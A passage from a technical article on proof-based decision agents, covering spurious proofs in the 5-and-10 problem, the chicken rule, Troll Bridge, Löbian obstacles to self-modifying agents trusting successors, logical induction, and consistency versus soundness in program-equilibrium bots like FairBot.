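2. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. A_k looks for this proof before any other proof about the action 10, so it records 0 for that action.
3. A_k then takes 5, which makes S(k) true.
4. T can carry out lines 1 to 3 for all large k at once, which gives □_k S(k) → S(k).
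5. By the bounded Löb's theorem, S(k) has a proof for every large k, with a length that grows only with lg k. A_k finds it and takes 5.

Raising the limit from a million to 10^100 does not change the result, because the spurious proof grows by only a few hundred symbols. The argument also assumes nothing about whether T is consistent.

Search order matters at line 2. If A_k looked first for a proof that taking 10 pays 10, it would find one based on U's code, record 10 and take the better action. S(k) would then be false, and T could refute it by running both programs, so T could not prove S(k) unless T were inconsistent.

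Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the choice depends on this order when A has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether a sentence has a proof in PA. The choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff that A tries to prove for that action. His theorem gives these results for the 5-and-10 problem.

| First payoff tried for 5 | First payoff tried for 10 | A takes |
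|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10, if A resolves ties in favour of 10 |

Apart from ties, A takes 5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for 5.

### Bad search orders can arise by accident

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) shows that a spurious proof can result from a less obvious bias than looking first for a proof that 10 dollars are worth nothing, which nobody would program deliberately. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate program Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Q searches only for a proof of the sentence X, which in the present example is "taking 5 pays 5, and not taking 5 pays at most 5".

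If Q finds a proof of X, the agent takes 5 and X becomes true. So T proves that if X is provable, then X is true, and by Löb's theorem T proves X. The agent loses 5 dollars even though it checks every step of the proof Q gives it. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these programs with Slepnev, commented that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and he called this "motivated skepticism".

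A designer could build in the same bias for a sensible reason. Suppose U runs a long computation before it pays the 10 dollars. The natural proof about that branch must follow the computation, but the spurious proof can skip it and stays short. A program that starts with the actions whose consequences look easiest to prove would look at 5 first and may never switch from it. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the program to the right action.

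A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a world U that would cause a search that tries shorter proofs first to find a spurious proof. In this proposal, U itself searches for proofs about A in PA + Con(PA). Slepnev replied that one step of the argument does not hold for every A and U, and the discussion went no further. The difficulty is that T has to prove that A finds the spurious proof *first*, which it usually cannot do without ruling out all the shorter strings.

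### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Nesov found a remedy that doesn't depend on a good order. Before A searches for proofs about consequences, it checks whether T proves that A won't take some action. If so, A takes that action at once. People who work on these programs call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

```
program A:
    for each action a:
        if T has a proof of at most m symbols that A() ≠ a:
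            output a and halt
    for each action a:
        record the first u for which T has a proof of at most k symbols
            of "if A() = a, then U() = u"
    output the action with the highest recorded payoff
```

If T is consistent, the first loop never finds a proof. Suppose it found a proof that A() ≠ 5. Then A would output 5, and T would prove A() = 5 by tracing the run, which contradicts the first proof. The same argument works for every action, so for each action a, a consistent T has no proof of at most m symbols that A() ≠ a.

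T has longer proofs of this kind. If A takes 10, a trace of its run proves A() = 10 and therefore A() ≠ 5. But no such proof fits within m, so A can infer nothing about what it will do from the empty search.

This gap between short and long proofs keeps the second loop from finding spurious proofs. Suppose the natural proof that taking 10 pays 10 has n symbols, and A also finds a proof of at most k symbols that taking 10 pays 0. Together they prove that A does not take 10, since the payoff would have to be both 10 and 0. This combined proof has at most k + n + c symbols, where c is the number of symbols needed to join the two. If m is at least that large, the first search would find the combined proof, which is impossible if T is consistent. So there is no spurious proof of k symbols or fewer.

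With n = 2,000, k = 100,000 and c = 100, a first search up to m = 102,100 is enough. In general, A records only true payoffs and picks the best action if T is consistent, each action has a natural proof of at most k symbols, and m is at least k + c plus the length of the longest natural proof. The order of the second search no longer matters. In terms of Löb's theorem, if A found the spurious proof, it would now take 10, making the proof's conclusion false instead of true.

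### Choosing the limits

The condition on m requires someone to know roughly how long the natural proofs are. Slepnev removed this requirement in *a model of udt without proof limits* (2012). His program first searches with no limit until it has one proof for each action. Let L be the number of symbols in the longest of these proofs. The program then searches all proofs shorter than f(L) = 10^L symbols for a proof that it avoids some action, and applies the chicken rule if it finds one.

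A spurious proof must state its conclusion, which mentions U, so L is probably larger than the length of U's source code. In simple problems, 10^L symbols are then more than enough for the natural proof and for the combined proof that would trigger the chicken rule. The program fails if the natural proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. Such a failure is possible in principle because a short program U can run for far more than 10^L steps, although Slepnev had found no decision problem where it happens.

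One reader asked whether f(L) = L + 1 would work as well. Nesov answered that a larger gap makes the surviving proof clearly better than the alternatives, which would otherwise be only a few symbols longer. Slepnev conceded that L + 1 should work in practice, and said he wanted f to grow fast mainly for "psychological reassurance" and easier proofs. A limit of L + 1 would exclude any spurious proof that first shows A() ≠ a and then adds a made-up payoff. But the argument above excludes every spurious proof only if the second search's limit is also long enough for the natural proof.

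An earlier post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), avoided length limits by giving A and U an oracle for provability. Slepnev objected there that a length limit is a "magic constant" that cannot be derived from the world program. With the oracle, A always takes the action that T proves to be optimal, if there is one. But no real program can do this, and T has to be sound. T can prove the result of a bounded search, so proving a false prediction about A would make it inconsistent. It cannot in general prove what an oracle answers, so T could prove a false prediction and still be consistent, as a reader of the post noticed.

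### Starting with the best outcome

A suitable search order can serve the same purpose as the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every policy (a rule for choosing actions) and adopts the first one that provably leads to that outcome. *A different angle on UDT* uses the same loop and gives the same reason for it, which is that the order prevents the algorithm from finding harmful spurious proofs.

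If T is consistent, the algorithm gets at least the highest payoff that T can prove for any action with a proof of at most k symbols. Suppose the algorithm finds a proof that taking action a implies payoff u. It immediately takes a. If the payoff were anything but u, T could prove this by running both programs, and so would be inconsistent.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the algorithm first looks for a proof that some action yields 10. A proof that taking 5 yields 10 would make it take 5 and receive 5, so a consistent T has no such proof within the limit. The algorithm therefore finds the natural proof that taking 10 yields 10. Slepnev's original 2010 program has the same guarantee, because it checks *all* proofs up to the limit before it picks the largest payoff. Only programs that stop at the first payoff they prove for each action need the chicken rule.

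The guarantee holds only if k is large enough. If the computation in the 10-dollar branch is so long that no proof about it fits within k, the algorithm finds only the proof about 5 dollars and takes the 5 dollars.

Benson-Tilsen explains how the two remedies are related. Suppose A starts its search for every action with an impossibly high payoff. If T proved A() ≠ a, it would also prove that a leads to this payoff, and A would take an action for which it had such a proof, so this search order amounts to the chicken rule. He proves that for his oracle programs, only search orders that start with an impossibly high payoff, or with the highest possible payoff if there is one, guarantee the best action for all possible payoffs.

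He doesn't much like the result, because the program seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and it's unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also harder to state for programs that reason with probabilities. A rule of taking any action that has probability 0 may only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive fraction.

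### What the proved implications mean

All these guarantees concern the action that A takes. They do not show that the implications about other actions describe what would have happened if A had taken them. One early reader of Slepnev's 2010 post pointed out that "if A had taken the other action, the payoff would have been 5" has no clear meaning in this setting beyond the fact that the search found a certain theorem.

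The same reader imagined a program that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them. Suppose U returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An "evil" probability function could give 99% to both "if the program takes action 1, U returns 1" and "if the program takes action 2, U returns 5". The program would then take action 2, and both sentences would be true. Measuring how rarely the function gives high probability to false sentences would not reveal the problem.

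The algorithm also fails when it evaluates another agent, since it is reliable about itself only because it acts on what it finds. Soares and Fallenstein consider three policies, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and an agent whose code is only "output Low". T proves that this agent does not choose Med, so it proves that choosing Med would yield 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it returns Med as the agent's best policy. A length limit doesn't prevent this error, because the proof that a constant program outputs Low is very short.

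The chicken rule also causes a problem when A deals with other programs. If A applies the rule to proofs of length up to m, a consistent T has no proof much shorter than m that A cooperates, since a few more symbols would turn it into a proof that A does not defect. A FairBot whose limit is well below m therefore defects against A, whatever A does. A reader of Slepnev's 2012 post raised the same problem for a version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor. Slepnev replied that his predictor uses a stronger theory than A's, so it may have a short proof where A has only a long one, but he agreed that this design of A fails there as well.

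Being able to predict others can also hurt a program. Soares and Fallenstein retell a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the sum is at most 10. A human playing against a program, who knows that it will predict the human's move, writes 9. The program proves that its best reply is 1, and gets 1 dollar.

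### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and the best-first order both make A's choice depend on the consistency of T, which T cannot prove. Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem that exploits this, and Abram Demski presented it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). A can cross a bridge or stay. A gets 0 for staying and 10 for crossing, but if A crosses and T is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and A gets −10.

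A simple version of A_k crosses if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that crossing has a payoff of 10, and otherwise stays. Let S(k) be the sentence "if A_k crosses, the payoff is −10". We can carry out the following argument inside T.

1. Suppose that S(k) has a proof of at most k symbols and that A_k crosses.
2. A_k crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10.
3. T can verify that A_k found this proof, so T proves that A_k crosses. It then proves that the payoff is both 10 and −10, so T is inconsistent.
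4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

Lines 1 to 4 show that if S(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then S(k) is true. By the bounded Löb's theorem, T proves S(k) for all large k. If T is consistent, A_k never crosses, although the troll would have left the bridge alone.

Eisenstat's original post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, used this to argue against the idea that implications with shorter proofs are more sensible. The strange implication, that crossing is disastrous, has a proof of length about lg k. T also proves the sensible one, that crossing yields 10, from a run of A_k in which it stays. That proof must be longer than k, because otherwise A_k would have found it and crossed.

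The outcome can change if the troll also has a length limit. Suppose it blows up the bridge only if T has a contradiction of at most m symbols. If k is large enough compared with m to leave room for a proof of Con_T(m), A_k finds a proof that crossing gives 10 and crosses safely. If m is large enough to cover the contradiction in line 3, the earlier argument still works and A_k stays. For this, m must be at least a little more than 2k + ℰ(k), where ℰ is the proof expansion function.

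Demski objects to A's reason for staying, though not to the decision itself, since A cannot prove that the bridge is safe. A is certain that crossing would end badly, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. One commenter found this reasoning sane, because if A crossed, it must have proved its own consistency, which would mean it was inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out a move's consequences without first assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise, a good move could look insane merely because the player always avoids it. Another commenter, Stuart, noted that the argument depends on what A does by default. Demski replied that one can adapt the troll to a different default, and that it would be worrying enough if A's good sense depended on its default.

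A version with probabilities makes the complaint stronger. This agent assigns probability 0 to everything T refutes, takes any action that has probability 0, and otherwise maximises expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0. A similar argument makes the agent certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it refuses to cross even if the explosion would cost it only a millionth of a dollar, instead of weighing a small risk against a gain of 10 as one would expect. According to Demski, an agent that learns from experience may cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

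Demski calls the result a catch-22. Without the chicken rule, agents like these are open to the far more common spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 kind, but the rule makes the Troll Bridge argument possible. An agent without the rule would need another way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of what would happen if a program did something it does not do. Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, and that agents that reason logically will have to remain vulnerable to it.

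## Trusting one's own proofs and those of a successor

Building another program is also an action, so before an agent that acts only on proofs can write an improved version of itself, it has to prove that the new version will act well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if agents of that design are willing to build successors of the same design, as each tile on a floor continues the pattern of the last.

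The agent can't solve the problem by predicting everything its successor will do, because a successor worth building will prove things the agent has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the agent's trust to rest on how the successor chooses, without predicting what it will choose. They call this the Vingean principle. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) poses the same problem for successors far more intelligent than the agent.

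### A program that opens a valve

Suppose agent A wants to put a program B in charge of a valve. Leaving the valve shut is safe, but opening it might flood a room. Let S be the sentence "opening the valve does not flood the room".

```
program B:
    for each string s, shortest first:
        if s is a proof of S in T:
            open the valve and halt
```

A also reasons in T, and it will install B only if it can prove that B does not flood the room.

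1. If B never opens the valve, the room stays dry.
2. If B opens the valve, it has found a proof of S, so □S is true. T can read this off B's code.
3. So B floods the room only if □S is true and S is false.

T therefore proves that "B does not flood the room" is equivalent to □S → S. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S → S only if it proves S, so A can approve B only if T already settles the question that B was supposed to settle. A proof that B is safe would yield a proof of S that is at most polynomially longer. Anyone who trusts T would install B, but an agent that uses T cannot justify doing so, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

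Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a more general design. Their agent has a fallback action and an untrusted component, the suggester, which may propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high. The agent takes the proposed action if it verifies the proof, and the fallback action otherwise. If T's theorems are true, this agent never does worse than its fallback, but T cannot use that argument for a successor with the same design. If T had reflection for all such claims, Löb's theorem would let it prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the fallback would be the worst policy possible.

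The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine faces a further difficulty, because it has to prove that rewriting itself is better than carrying on but cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine could accept a proof of anything, so by carrying on it might happen to adopt the best policy of all.

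A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested a simpler test, in which A would check only that B acts on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. B passes easily, but A approves B for following a rule, without proving anything about the room. The restriction also prevents every later agent from adopting a better logic. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, preferred a similar restriction, assuming that part of a learning system stays fixed, because the Löbian obstacle adds a lot of difficulty.

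### Successors with a length limit

Let B_k be the same program with its search limited to proofs of at most k symbols. "B_k does not flood the room" is then equivalent to □_k S → S, which T proves for every k, whether S is true or false. A can therefore approve B_k without proving or refuting S, as long as the proof of □_k S → S fits within A's own length limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that vouching for a successor with limit k always takes 10k symbols. An agent with a limit of 10^12 can then approve a successor with a limit of 10^11, which can approve one with a limit of 10^10, and so on. The twelfth successor has a limit of one symbol and can't prove anything. If useful work requires a limit of at least a million symbols, only the first six successors are useful. If vouching took 2k symbols, nineteen would be useful, and if it took k² symbols, only one would be. A does not have to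 vouch for the later generations separately, because when B_k approves its own successor, it is taking another action based on a proof within its limit.

The known bounds, which concern the finite consistency statement Con_T(k), don't show that the proof limits in such a chain have to shrink. When T can easily refute S, a proof that B_k is safe is nearly a proof of Con_T(k), as in the game between FairBot_k and CupodTrollBot. It therefore takes at least about k/(lg k)² symbols in the proof systems that Pudlák's sharper bound covers. If the hidden constant were 1, this bound would still allow an agent with a limit of 10^12 to approve a successor with a limit of about 2.6 × 10^15. Whether an agent can approve a successor with its own limit depends on the proof system.

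A may also need more from B_k than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove false claims. How much more depends on what B_k proves. Finite consistency is enough for claims that a short computation can check. T could quickly refute a false claim of this kind, so a short proof of it would lead to a fairly short contradiction.

This argument fails for claims that some certificate exists, such as "this network has a route that avoids every fault", because a false claim of this kind may have no short refutation. Pudlák formulates a finite reflection principle for such claims, by which the certificate exists if the claim has a proof of at most n symbols. He conjectures that no theory can prove the finite reflection principles of all other theories in polynomial length. This would follow from the corresponding conjecture about finite consistency, but proving it would still show that NP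 ≠ co-NP.

The outlook is better for a theory's own proofs, because the truth definitions behind the polynomial upper bound should also give polynomial-length proofs of □_k S → S in theories such as PA. But the published bounds are for proofs of consistency, and they do not supply a constant that would let us replace the invented 10k with a real budget.

A single proof that B_k is safe for every k would save A symbols, because each particular case would then need only about lg k more. However, T can prove "for all k, □_k S → S" only if it proves S, since this statement is equivalent to □S → S and Löb's theorem applies again. A similar problem arises when the claim varies with the limit. Suppose S(k) is about opening the valve k times. If T proves □_k S(k) → S(k) for all k in a single proof, then by Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, T proves S(k) for all large k. So A can show in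 this way that B_k is safe for all large k together only if T already proves that the corresponding actions are safe.

### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in itself can be worse for an agent than too little. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants someone to press a button at some point, but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

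This is the procrastination paradox. The argument works if the agent's theory has reflection for its own proofs. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory can't trust its later self, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any way around the Löbian obstacle must also block this reasoning. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically help. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that does this turned out to have almost the same problem.

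With a length limit, the paradox turns into something familiar. Suppose that at every step the agent waits if it finds a proof of at most k symbols of the sentence C, "if the agent waits now, it will press the button later". Since nothing changes between steps, the search gives the same result each time. If it finds a proof, the agent waits forever and C is false. If it finds none, the agent would press at the next step, so C is true. T can prove this, which gives

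⊢ C ↔ ¬□_k C.

C is therefore a bounded Gödel sentence. If T is consistent, it has no proof of C within k symbols, so the agent presses the button immediately. In the earlier chain of shrinking limits, an agent may be able to prove that a later one will press, and so delay, but the twelfth successor presses at the latest, because no proof fits within its limit of one symbol.

Another remedy is to discount the value of later presses. If pressing the button is worth 10% less at each step, then "someone presses it eventually" no longer shows that waiting is as good as pressing now. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant thought that discounting would probably allow a proof that an agent acts optimally, but wasn't sure that we want discounting. An agent that discounts would count a flourishing civilisation that dies out after a long enough time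 as almost as good as one that lasts forever.

### Chains of theories

An agent can completely trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, however long the successor's proofs are. These theories are consistent if set theory is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a kind of very large infinite set.

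After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't continue this way, but it can still approve successors with length limits. An agent using T₁ needs only a short proof to approve a T₀ agent with a limit of 10^100. If approving a successor with limit k takes a proof of length 10k, the figure invented for this example, that T₀ agent could start a chain of about a hundred more.

An endless chain would need an infinite sequence of theories, each proving that everything the next one proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a sequence, but Fallenstein explains in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that its theories are consistent but unsound. A theorem that Yudkowsky credits to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that the unsoundness is unavoidable.

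Suppose that on day n, an agent presses the button unless Tₙ proves the sentence Bₙ, "some agent presses the button after day n". Tₙ can reason as follows:

1. If the agent on day n + 1 presses the button, then Bₙ is true.
2. If that agent does not press it, then Tₙ₊₁ proves Bₙ₊₁. Everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so some agent presses the button after day n + 1, and Bₙ is true again.

So Tₙ proves Bₙ for every n. But then no agent ever presses the button, and every Bₙ is false.

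The theories can still be consistent, because in a non-standard model the pressing can happen on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary number. One such chain gives Tₙ the axiom "if n does not code a contradiction in set theory, then everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". If set theory is consistent, the condition holds for every ordinary n, so Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. But some models contain a non-standard number N that meets the definition of a code for a contradiction in set theory. In those models the axiom of T_N is vacuously true, so the chain ends at N, which is larger than every ordinary number.

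Fallenstein avoided this problem by requiring less trust. There is an infinite sequence of *sound* theories in which each proves that the next one's theorems are true if they have the form "for every number m, m passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. "The room never floods" has this form, since one can check each day separately. Bₙ does not, because it is the statement that an agent presses the button on some day. The agents in such a chain can therefore trust each other to avoid a disaster forever, but not to achieve something eventually.

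This restricted trust is enough to compare plans that go on forever, if later payoffs are discounted. Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that add up the payoffs of all future steps, with weights that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The claim that one plan is at least as good as another then has the required form. It is equivalent to saying that for any two times t and t′, the first plan's weighted payoffs up to t, plus the most that could follow, are at least the second plan's weighted payoffs up to t′. If the payoffs and weights are computable fractions, a program can test this for each pair of times. Fallenstein and Soares argue from this that such agents can justify an endless series of rewrites, but they don't give the full proof.

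### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss an approach that lets every agent use the same theory. They call it parametric polymorphism, after the programming technique of writing one piece of code that works for many types of data. In a simple version, one adds a constant κ to T without specifying which number it stands for. The new theory, T\*, has the following axiom for every formula φ:

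> If κ > 0 and T\* proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

T\* can infer that what it proves is true, but only with κ lowered by 1. If T is sound, everything T\* proves is true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. The new axioms are true for κ = 0 because their condition fails, so all theorems of T\* hold for κ = 0. The new axioms are therefore true for κ = 1, so all theorems hold for κ = 1 too, and so on.

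Suppose that each agent acts only if T\* proves that the room will then stay dry for κ days. An agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule from tomorrow:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act on a proof in T\* that the room stays dry for κ days from tomorrow. By the new axiom, it stays dry for at least κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
3. If the agent can also prove that the room stays dry today, this makes κ days in all.

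This works for every generation, with no length limit. Since the theorem holds for every κ, an outsider who trusts T\* can conclude that the room stays dry forever.

The agents themselves can't draw that conclusion, and they must always allow for the possibility that κ is 0. If κ > 0 were an axiom of T\*, then T\* would prove that a proof of 0 = 1 in T\* implies 0 = 1, and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. These agents also can't rely on a successor to do something eventually. In the button example, the agent needs κ > 0 to conclude from a successor's proof that the button will get pressed, and T\* does not prove κ > 0. So the agent presses the button itself.

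### Believing a theory consistent without a proof

Another approach is to stop requiring proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to sentences that no one has yet proved or refuted. Levine describes it as a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the system's probability for the sentence that day. A slow process lists the theorems of T one by one. The system is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

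Suppose that T is consistent, and let f be any computable function, such as a tower of n twos. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the finite consistency statement Con_T(f(n)) approaches 1 as n grows. The inductor does not have to find a proof of the statement. Such a proof would have at least f(n)^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0, even though the statement stays short.

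A trader's strategy shows why this works.

1. On a day when Con_T(f(n)) costs less than $0.90, the trader buys one share. It then makes no further purchase until that share has paid out.
2. T proves Con_T(f(n)) by checking every string, so the sentence eventually appears on the list of theorems. The share is then worth $1, and the trader has made more than 10 cents.
3. If the price fell below $0.90 on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat this forever. Its profits would be unlimited, although it never has more than 90 cents at risk.
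4. A logical inductor does not allow this, so from some day on the price is always at least $0.90. The same argument works for $0.99 and for every other price below $1.

The wait in line 2 may be unimaginably long, but the criterion sets no limit on how long a trader waits.

The argument requires only that the sentences be theorems a program can quickly list, so it also applies to bounded reflection. T proves □_f(n) S → S for every n, so the inductor becomes almost certain that the valve program with limit f(n) will not flood the room. It can do so without settling S and without the proof that an agent with a length limit would need.

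The inductor becomes nearly certain that there is no contradiction up to f(n), however fast f grows, but it always leaves some probability for a contradiction somewhere. This is because T does not prove Con(T), and the limiting probability of a sentence that T does not prove is always below 1. If T does not refute Con(T) either, the limiting probability of Con(T) is also above 0.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about any particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if all its prices on the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, because any given trader could gain only a finite amount from the change. An inductor may therefore give Con_T(f(n)) probability 0 on each of those days. An agent that has to decide today whether to install a successor learns from the theorem only that its doubts will eventually fade. The known algorithm for logical induction is also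 far too slow to run in practice.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their own later probabilities. Roughly, suppose an inductor estimates each day how likely S is, given that it will assign S a probability above 0.9 on a certain later day. Over time, these estimates approach at least 0.9. This resembles reflection, with high probability in place of proof, but it does not force the inductor to believe S.

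### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent can trust its future beliefs and still lack a reason to leave its future decisions alone. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results about the decisions of agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the original obstacle but does not by itself show that any agent tiles.

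The simplest theorem by Demski and colleagues is about a version of updateless decision theory that chooses a complete policy at once. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. So if payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because one calculation settles every choice, and the agent never has to trust a later decision in the way the Vingean principle would require.

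An agent that makes each choice separately does have to trust its later self, and the two may have trouble coordinating. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would gain by changing itself into an agent that always presses green. A theorem about such agents needs an assumption that rules out these problems. Demski and colleagues call their first assumption of this kind "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

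They then replace it with a narrower assumption, which they call faith in joint argmax. The agent expects that leaving a later choice to its usual rule, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, is at least as good as forcing any particular action now. An agent that cannot foresee its later calculations exactly may be slightly wrong about this. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that builds on their proof, shows that if the agent's estimate is off by at most some amount, such as 0.01, it will not prefer any self-modification by more than that amount. To remove this remaining incentive, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the available self-modifications together. The note does not prove that this happens.

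## Which conclusions need consistency and which need soundness

Papers about proof-based agents often assume that T is sound, but most of their conclusions need only a weaker assumption. Showing that a search succeeds usually requires no assumption about T, because the program finds the proof even if T is inconsistent. Showing that a search fails requires at least some form of consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

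Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for large k, whether or not T is consistent or sound. By the bounded Löb's theorem, each copy finds a proof that they both cooperate, and it cooperates because it found that proof. If T were inconsistent, FairBot_k would also cooperate with DefectBot, the program that always defects, once k was large enough. DIMCID's defection against every opponent doesn't depend on T's consistency or soundness either, and neither does the spurious proof that makes an agent take 5 dollars instead of 10.

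### Opponents that halt

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) assumes that PA is sound when showing that FairBot has this property. Both *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* and Duclaux and colleagues also use soundness for FairBot_k. If the opponent halts, a much weaker assumption is enough.

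Suppose that FairBot_k cooperates with an opponent X that halts with output D.

1. FairBot_k has found a proof in T of at most k symbols that X cooperates.
2. X's run is a computation that halts, so T can trace it and prove that X does not cooperate. Let R be the number of symbols in this proof.
3. The two proofs together give a contradiction of at most k + R + c symbols, where c is the cost of joining them.

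So X cannot exploit FairBot_k if Con_T(k + R + c) is true. Even an inconsistent theory can satisfy this condition. Suppose the shortest contradiction in T has a trillion symbols, k is a million and c is 100. Then no opponent can exploit FairBot_k if T can trace the opponent's run in 999 billion symbols. If k were slightly above a trillion, FairBot_k would find the contradiction, derive from it that its opponent cooperates, and cooperate with any program that has a short description.

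R can be very large if X runs a long search before it defects. But any proof that X defects is enough for line 2, and some are much shorter than a trace of the run.

The match between FairBot_k and CupodBot_k is an example. The symmetry argument of Duclaux and colleagues leaves two possible outcomes, and they use soundness to exclude the one where FairBot_k cooperates and CupodBot_k defects. In that outcome, CupodBot_k has found a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot_k defects. T can verify this proof in ℰ(k) symbols and conclude that CupodBot_k defects. But FairBot_k has found a proof that CupodBot_k cooperates, so T proves a contradiction in about k + ℰ(k) symbols. Finite consistency up to that length is therefore enough to exclude this outcome, which leaves only the other one.

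CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, needs finite consistency up to a slightly greater length than FairBot_k does. If CIMCIC were exploited, T would also have to prove that CIMCIC cooperates in order to reach a contradiction, which adds about ℰ(k) symbols for verifying the proof CIMCIC found.

The claim that no FairBot_k cooperates with DefectBot, whatever the limit k, requires the full consistency of T. If T has a contradiction, then for some k FairBot_k finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so cooperates itself. The claim is therefore equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, it proves the claim for each k separately, but it can't prove the single statement that covers every k.

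### Opponents that may run forever

Let FairBot_k search for proofs in U = PA + ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, then U is also consistent, but its added axiom is false. FairBot_k's opponent is the following program.

```
program Z:
    for each string s, shortest first:
        if s is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA:
            output C and halt
```

U's false axiom is that Z's search succeeds, so U has a short proof that Z cooperates. For moderately large k, FairBot_k finds this proof and cooperates, while Z runs forever. Z never defects, but FairBot_k gets 0 if the rules count failing to return a move as defection.

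To prevent this, T must not prove, in at most k symbols, any false claim that a program halts with a certain output. Requiring this for every k amounts to Σ1-soundness. Consistency is not enough, because no finite computation refutes the claim that Z halts.

Suppose Z instead stops after checking all strings of up to j symbols, and then defects. For each j, U correctly proves that this version defects, by checking each of those strings. If U is consistent, it therefore has no proof that this version cooperates, so FairBot_k defects against it.

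The same contrast holds for provability in general. U proves □(0 = 1), whether the box refers to proofs in PA or in U itself, but for each particular k, it proves ¬□_k(0 = 1). Any theory T that extends PA proves whichever of □_k φ and ¬□_k φ is true, and if T is consistent, it does not prove the other. So if a consistent T proves □_k φ, then φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Without the length limit, the step from ⊢ □φ to ⊢ φ relies on Σ1-soundness.

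This works only when k is a particular number. For each such k, U proves that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, but U also proves that *some* FairBot_k cooperates with DefectBot.

Consistency is also enough to guarantee that a claim is true when T proves that something never happens. Suppose T proves that a simulated room never floods, but the simulation floods on day 500. Then T also proves that the room floods, because the first 500 days can be computed step by step, so T is inconsistent. If T proves that the room will eventually be dry, Σ1-soundness is needed to guarantee that it will be. Σ1-soundness is not enough for a claim such as "the pump fails only finitely often", which no finite run can confirm or refute.

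### Proving the wrong sentence

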